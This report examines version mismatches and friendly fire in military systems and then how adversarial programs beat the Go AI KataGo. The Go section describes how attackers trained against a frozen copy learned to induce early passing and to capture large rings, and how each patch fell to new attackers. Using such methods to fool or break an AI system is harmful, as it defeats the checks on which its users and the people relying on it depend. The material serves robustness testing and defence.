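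Faulty equipment only partly explained the incident. The investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that crew members hadn't followed procedures. After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", an officer took almost five minutes to give any order to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and a lack of cohesion, and doesn't mention software.

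The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. An official complained to investigators that a two-day group exercise had left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. A longer exercise might have exposed both the faulty equipment and the poor coordination, because it is hard to test how ships interact when the ships are apart.

None of these accounts lists mismatched software versions as a cause. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. If many ships had the same fault, one outdated ship is unlikely to explain it, although a fault between two systems can still depend on which versions they are running. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, according to TWZ. Those corrections create new software versions, and the ships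 are unlikely to all receive them on the same day.

### Drone boats from rival makers

In July 2025, a drone boat built by Saronic and another built by BlackSea collided during a US Navy test off California. Jeans, who obtained videos of the collision for Reuters, reported that one boat stalled and the other ran into its side while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. An anonymous person with direct knowledge of both incidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied such software for some of the boats, though the company says it stands behind its product. One anonymous source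 is weak evidence, and the source didn't mention mismatched software versions.

This arrangement would need many combined tests even if every boat had the latest software. With three versions of the onboard software from each of two makers, and three versions of the external software, there are 18 combinations. A useful test for each would be to cut the boat's engine, or interrupt the messages between the two programs, while another boat approaches. The July collision shows that the approaching boat needs testing too, since a boat ahead can stall for reasons unrelated to software.

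Investigators can judge whether mismatched software versions contributed to an accident only if somebody recorded what each machine was running. That record should cover the control station, the radio firmware and the mission data as well as the main program, because a mismatch in any of these can cause problems.

### Friendly drones over Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have had trouble telling their own drones from Russian ones. Before they introduced an identification system called UA DroneID, their own jammers, air defences and interceptors caused up to half of their drone losses, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. Crews often coordinated their flights in chat groups.

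Infantry soldiers have little time to check a chat group when they hear a drone. Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* reports that, according to a Ukrainian drone operator named Zhluktenko, frightened soldiers sometimes jam every frequency they can. Another operator said that some soldiers try to shoot down every drone they see. A firmware update that moved a friendly drone to a new channel would not help much if soldiers were jamming every channel.

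Russian forces have a similar problem. In April 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* described mobile air defence groups that often didn't know where friendly drones would fly. Soldiers shot down their own side's drones, then tried to pass the wreckage off as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government outlet with a reason to publicise such stories, but rewards for downing enemy drones would distort any army's records. Developers who rely on those records could underestimate how often their own side shoots down drones running a new version.

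The volunteer group Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs launched UA DroneID in 2023, with support from two Ukrainian ministries. The system shows friendly drones and their flight data on military maps in real time. By September 2025, more than 15 manufacturers had connected their drones. Aerorozvidka says that friendly-fire cases fell by about 90%. If friendly fire had caused 50 of every 100 drone losses, a 90% cut would leave five out of 55, or about 9%, with other losses unchanged. The 90% figure comes from one of the system's developers, and some of the drop may be due to other improvements in how units coordinated over the same period.

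Identification also adds another piece of software that has to match across the fleet. The developers plan to protect their modules in case the enemy captures one. After a capture, they would probably also need to change the secret codes, and an air defence crew could not use the signal to tell a friendly drone that had missed the change from an enemy one.

A drone that transmits a signal to identify itself may also be easier for the enemy to find. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, who heads Aerorozvidka, acknowledged in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that identification can affect a drone's visibility. Russia's version uses the same national IFF protocol as its crewed aircraft and weighs less than 90 grams, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones*. At that weight, the equipment is a small burden for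 most drones, and the risk of detection is the larger drawback.

### Version checks and stable interfaces

Before they cooperate, drones can compare software versions and share targets only if testers have approved that combination. The check should also cover mission data, radio firmware and any learned recogniser, because the main program's version number would not show differences in them. Drones that fail the check can still fly separately, but testers need to test that mode too, and the operator needs to know which drones are using it.

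Checking drones' software versions by radio gives the enemy another signal to detect, jam or forge. A crew can avoid this by checking the versions on the ground and sorting the drones before take-off. Sorting also makes it more practical to require that every drone in a group run the same version. If 80% of the drones have the new version and groups of ten are picked at random, only about 11% of the groups will meet that requirement. A unit with 100 drones can instead sort them into eight groups with the new version and two with the old.

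Another remedy is to keep the messages between machines the same while the software behind them changes. Dronecode, an open-source drone project hosted by the Linux Foundation, describes MAVLink-M as a common language for military drones, payloads and command systems from any manufacturer. It builds on MAVLink, a civilian message format that more than a million vehicles use. The military messages have their own reserved block of identification numbers so that they don't conflict with the civilian ones, whereas Knight gave an old flag a new meaning.

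Governments are also trying to agree on common formats. In March 2026 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a declaration of intent to set shared data standards for counter-drone systems (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). Shared standards could help a British jammer receive an American drone's position.

A shared format doesn't ensure that a number means the same thing in both versions. The Patriot's two conversion routines both produced times in seconds, but the times differed. An old and a new recogniser might both send "90% confident" when the old one is right 90% of the time at that level and the new one only 75%. Testers therefore need to check both that a drone can read the numbers sent by a drone running another version and that it makes good decisions with them.

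To keep an interface stable, engineers must also keep supporting old messages, which can leave little-used code in the program for years. Such code can be dangerous if nobody retests it, as Knight's losses show. Engineers can limit the burden by announcing a date when they will remove an old message, provided that units have updated their drones by then.

### Minimum versions and separate areas

An army can also ban versions older than a certain release. Cutting six versions to three reduces the combinations with four enemy versions from 84 to 24. But somebody has to update or ground every older drone. Updating 1,000 drones at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about a week for three people working eight hours a day. Some drones may also have hardware that can't run the newer version.

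Requiring a minimum version can also force troops to give up older software that works better where they are. Some older versions of Russia's TLRS firmware seem to have worked better than newer ones in some places. Commanders could set the minimum by sector, but the fleet as a whole would then run more versions.

Updating every unit at once is also dangerous, because it shuts down the whole defence together. The Patriot crews lost at least an hour of protection each time they installed new software. Six batteries defended Dhahran's airfields and ports. Updating them one at a time would have kept five running, but the batteries would have been on two different versions until the last one finished. Air defences that must keep operating during an update therefore have to accept some version skew.

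If mixed versions can't work together safely, commanders can keep them apart by area, altitude or time. On a front with ten sectors, putting the new version in the five sectors at one end creates one boundary where old and new drones meet, while alternating the versions creates nine. But grouping the new drones conflicts with spreading them along the front at the start of a staged rollout. An army might use separate flying hours during that early stage, although half the fleet would then always be on the ground.

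Separation works less well when jamming pushes drones off course or when a unit isn't told where its neighbours are flying. It also can't protect aircraft that have to fly close to their own air defences. The Super Hornets near the Gettysburg, for example, were on their way to land on the carrier that the cruiser was defending.

### Holding fire when identity is uncertain

A weapon can be programmed not to attack anything it can't confidently identify. Whether this makes sense depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If hitting a friend does harm F and letting an enemy through does harm E, firing minimises the expected harm only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds F/(F + E).

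Suppose hitting a friendly jet would kill its crew of two and a missile reaching a ship would kill 20 sailors on average. The ship should fire if the chance that the contact is a missile is above about 9%. In the IFF example, a contact that doesn't reply still has a 77% chance of being a missile when the system misses 30% of friendly jets. A strict rule against firing would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. If there is time, the ship's crew would do better to find out that IFF is faulty, radio the aircraft and check whether it is following the route home. Each of these checks could lower the 77% considerably.

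Ukrainian interceptor crews sometimes hesitate over an unfamiliar drone because it might belong to Ukrainian intelligence and cost as much as $300,000, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert cited in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. Some of the drones they spare may be Russian ones flying home. If an escaped Russian drone would do $50,000 worth of damage, and shooting down a Ukrainian one would lose $300,000, a crew that counted only money should fire when it is more than 86% sure that the drone is Russian. If the drone were carrying explosives towards a barracks, the crew should fire on much weaker evidence.

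Waiting is usually less risky for an autonomous drone hunting vehicles. If it spares an enemy truck, another drone may find the truck later, whereas an attack on an ambulance or a friendly vehicle can't be undone. But a rule against attacking uncertain targets gives the enemy a reason to make its trucks hard to identify, for instance by painting friendly markings on them or copying an identification signal.

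A software update can make a friendly drone harder to recognise. If the new version flies lower and faster, an air defence crew that knew the old flight pattern may take it for an enemy drone, even though its identification signal hasn't changed. Before releasing the update widely, testers could fly both versions past crews with unloaded weapons, without telling them which is which, and count how often the crews would have fired at each.

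## Patching an AI against an opponent that adapts: the game of Go

An enemy, unlike a friendly air defence crew, keeps its software secret and changes it in response to each update to the weapon. Experiments with Go have reproduced this contest under controlled conditions. Researchers trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and trained new ones after each attempt to protect it. Patches stopped the attacks they targeted, but new attack programs still beat KataGo.

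### Two ways to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program uses these to search ahead. The more positions it examines per move, the better it plays. At 4,096 positions per move it is much stronger than the best humans, although the professional Shin Jin-seo won a 2026 match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start.

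Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal values. When KataGo played without searching ahead, the attacker soon learned to induce it to pass too early, then pass too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

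The researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing no longer affected the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patched version was about as strong as the original when the two played each other. A test team could reasonably have stopped there, because the patch had defeated the known attack without weakening the program.

Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When the original examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

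The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Yet KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring of stones. A weapon that attacks only when its recogniser is confident could fail in the same way, because an enemy can deceive the recogniser into being confident when it is wrong.

### Three defences and their new attackers

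Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, a retrained version won all 50 games against the ring attacker while examining only 32 positions per move. The researchers then trained the attacker further against retrained versions, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

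Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the continued retraining by KataGo's developers. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program with a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network worked mainly on small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

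The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' retraining, to December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' retraining, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
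| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker used about 1,400 GPU-days of computing (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) and won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions. The original ring attacker had used about 2,200 GPU-days and won more than 95% of games at that setting.

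The last attacker in the series, which had trained against every version of the defence, did much better than the separate one, though it had also used more than five times as much computing power. In a long war, the enemy is more likely to resemble the attacker that trained against every version. A test team new to a weapon may therefore underestimate how easily the enemy can beat it.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

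*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that alternates between the two designs. The researchers started games from 24 positions that already contained rings and played each position 30 times against the original ring attacker. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one. But the researchers didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the earlier defences had also done well until someone trained new attackers against them.

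David Wu, who created KataGo, said in a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that the problem was "still unsolved" as a matter of basic research. Adding examples by hand had corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but there were too many possible combinations to cover.

KataGo moved to transformer networks in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Stronger play is weak evidence of resistance to attack, since KataGo lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat, even though it was already far stronger than those amateurs. The new networks need to be tested against attackers trained to beat them, especially as the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost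 78% of its games against such an attacker.

Results outside Go are mixed. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game programs closely matched against each other could differ by 28 percentage points against an attacker trained to beat them, though it trained only one attacker per defence. *GPT-Red* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that training attackers and defenders together steadily improved a language model's resistance to attack in tests kept separate from the training.

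### Why the old test says little about the next attack

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research, a KataGo developer explained why patches keep failing. Rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in how they connect to the rest of the board, so there are a huge number of cases. They rarely arise when KataGo plays against itself. An attacker finds one or two that work and then has little reason to look for others.

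If a program has 50 such flaws and nine attackers each find a different one, fixing those nine leaves 41 for a tenth attacker to find. The program would pass all nine old tests, which is useful to know because those attacks may return. Fewer flaws would remain if one patch also fixed similar ones. In Go that happened less than people might expect, given that the variations that defeated KataGo look only slightly different to a human player.

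Testers can learn more by training several new attackers independently and checking how often they find the same flaw. Two attacks count as the same flaw if a patch for one also stops the other. If ten equally findable flaws remain, there is about a 70% chance that at least two of five attackers will find the same one. With 100 flaws, the chance is only about 10%. Finding five different flaws therefore suggests that many remain. Repeated discoveries are less reassuring if one flaw is much easier to find than the rest.

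Testers can also learn from how much effort a new attack takes. Suppose electronic warfare specialists needed two days to bring down last month's version of a drone and nine days to bring down this month's. The new version can still be beaten, but an enemy with similar skills would probably need longer too. Test results that listed both versions only as "failed" would not show this improvement.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

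In some contests, no version is best because each one loses to another. Wang and colleagues' attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. Game theorists call this cyclic dominance, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case.

Suppose three AI pilots for uncrewed fighters have the following chances of winning a dogfight. The figures are invented.

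| Pilot | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% |

An air force flies C because the enemy flies A. The enemy then switches to C as well, and the air force updates to B, which wins 80% of fights against C. This update would pass a test against the enemy's current pilot. But B loses 80% of its fights against A, which the air force's previous software could beat.

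The enemy could go back to A by reloading an old file, and some of its aircraft may never have stopped using it. If 10% of the enemy's fleet still flies A, updating from C to B raises the air force's win rate from 53% to 74%. If half the fleet does, the update lowers it from 65% to 50%. B and C do equally well when a third of the fleet flies A, so the decision to update depends on a proportion that intelligence officers may know only roughly.

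A regression suite that keeps past opponents would reveal the weakness before release. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied how past opponents affect training in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model repeatedly rewrote programs to beat earlier ones. Programs trained against a single opponent were specialists, each beating only about 28% of a collection of human-written programs. Training against a growing list of earlier winners produced programs that coped with a wider range of opponents. Keeping ten past opponents instead of one also reduced by 77% the number of cycles in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

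In the nine-round defence of KataGo, the training data included games from every earlier round. With enough search, the final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but it still lost to new ones. A test suite should therefore include both past and new opponents.

As the list of past opponents grows, each new one has less influence on the average win rate. Kumar and colleagues point out the same effect in their training method. With 20 opponents in a suite, a drone's win rate against the newest jammer could drop from 90% to 30%, and its average would fall by only three points. Testers should report each opponent separately and give more weight to the ones the enemy is using now.

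They also need working copies of old opponents that react to the weapon. Go researchers can store an attacker as a file, but an army may have to keep captured jammers in repair or maintain simulations of them. Since it can't keep everything, it makes sense to discard copies of equipment that the enemy has scrapped before copies of software that the enemy could reload overnight.

### Opponents that learn without an update

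An opponent can also adapt without new software. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a rock-paper-scissors program that counts how often a player repeats their last move, switches to the move that beats it, or switches to the move it beats. The program treats the most frequent choice as the player's next one, and plays whatever beats the resulting move.

Suppose a player has repeated the previous move 40 times, switched to the move that beats it 35 times and switched to the move that loses to it 33 times. The program predicts another repeat. If the last move was rock, the program plays paper, so the player can win with scissors, the move that loses to rock. By switching to the losing move each time, the player wins the next seven rounds. The counts for repeating and for switching to the losing move are then both 40, so the player has a 50% chance of winning the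 eighth round. If the player continues, the program wins every round after that.

The rule succeeds in all of the first seven rounds but is useless two rounds later. Neither player's software has changed, so the result would still count as current under the expiry model from the start of this report. A drone's evasive manoeuvre could lose its effect in the same way against an air defence system that learns from each engagement. Testers would need to repeat the manoeuvre against the same learning opponent, without resetting it between flights, to measure how quickly the success rate falls.

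### What separate tests miss

KataGo had played a vast number of games against itself, but rings of stones rarely formed in them. Rings became common only when another program steered the game towards them. Testing a system by itself can therefore miss situations that arise only from its interaction with an opponent.

This can happen without hostile intent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied programs that share a small kitchen in a cooking game. In one case, two programs blocked each other because each acted as if the other would move out of the way. Such a program works well with a partner that gives way, so a test with that kind of partner would not reveal the problem.

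Two opposing forces could escalate a confrontation in a similar way. In this invented example, two countries patrol a border with drones, and software decides how many to launch. Country X launches 1.2 drones for every one it sees on the other side, and Country Y launches 0.8. Each exchange multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so if Y starts with ten drones, it has about four in the air after 20 exchanges.

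Y's engineers then raise their figure from 0.8 to 0.9. They test the update against a scripted patrol of ten drones, and the software launches nine instead of eight, which doesn't look dangerous. But each exchange now multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, even though X hasn't changed anything. After 20 exchanges, or 20 minutes if each takes a minute, Y has about 47 drones in the air.

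The numbers shrink when the product of the two response rates is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Neither country can calculate the product because each knows only its own rate. Y's testers could replace the scripted patrol with a simulated opponent that responds, and try a range of rates. They would find that the new software is stable only if X launches fewer than about 1.11 drones for each of Y's, while the old software was stable up to 1.25. A commander could use this result even if nobody knows X's true rate. A fixed limit on launches without human approval would also stop the growth, whatever software X is running.

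Real encounters involve delays, poor sensors and people who may intervene, so they won't follow this arithmetic exactly. People can slow an escalation, but only if the software leaves them enough time.

### How war differs from Go

An attacker has an easier task in Go than in war in some ways. The researchers had a copy of KataGo, could play against it as often as their computers allowed, and trained against versions that didn't change in response. An enemy in war usually has to learn from real encounters, where it may lose a drone or reveal a jammer's position.

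A captured weapon could remove much of that protection. If engineers can extract its software and run it in a simulator, they can practise against it at little cost. Engineers who lack the exact software may still succeed with an attack developed against a different program. The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a human expert who studied the attacker's games beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

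Frequent updates can also protect a weapon, because they deny the enemy a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while an attacker is still learning. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. An army that can patch a known weakness in a day, while the enemy needs weeks to find another, may stay ahead even if no version would survive a long attack, provided that each patch doesn't reopen an older weakness.

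An opponent that adapts is also harder to defend against in war than in Go. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, and both players see the whole board. In war, an enemy can jam a camera, paint a truck, send civilians' vehicles down the same road or attack the workshop that installs the updates. Testers can't list every option in advance, and the weapon has to act on incomplete information.

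Finding flaws is also safer in Go than in war. KataGo's developers can lose thousands of games while they look for flaws, but the first sign of a new flaw in a weapon's software may be a strike on the wrong target.
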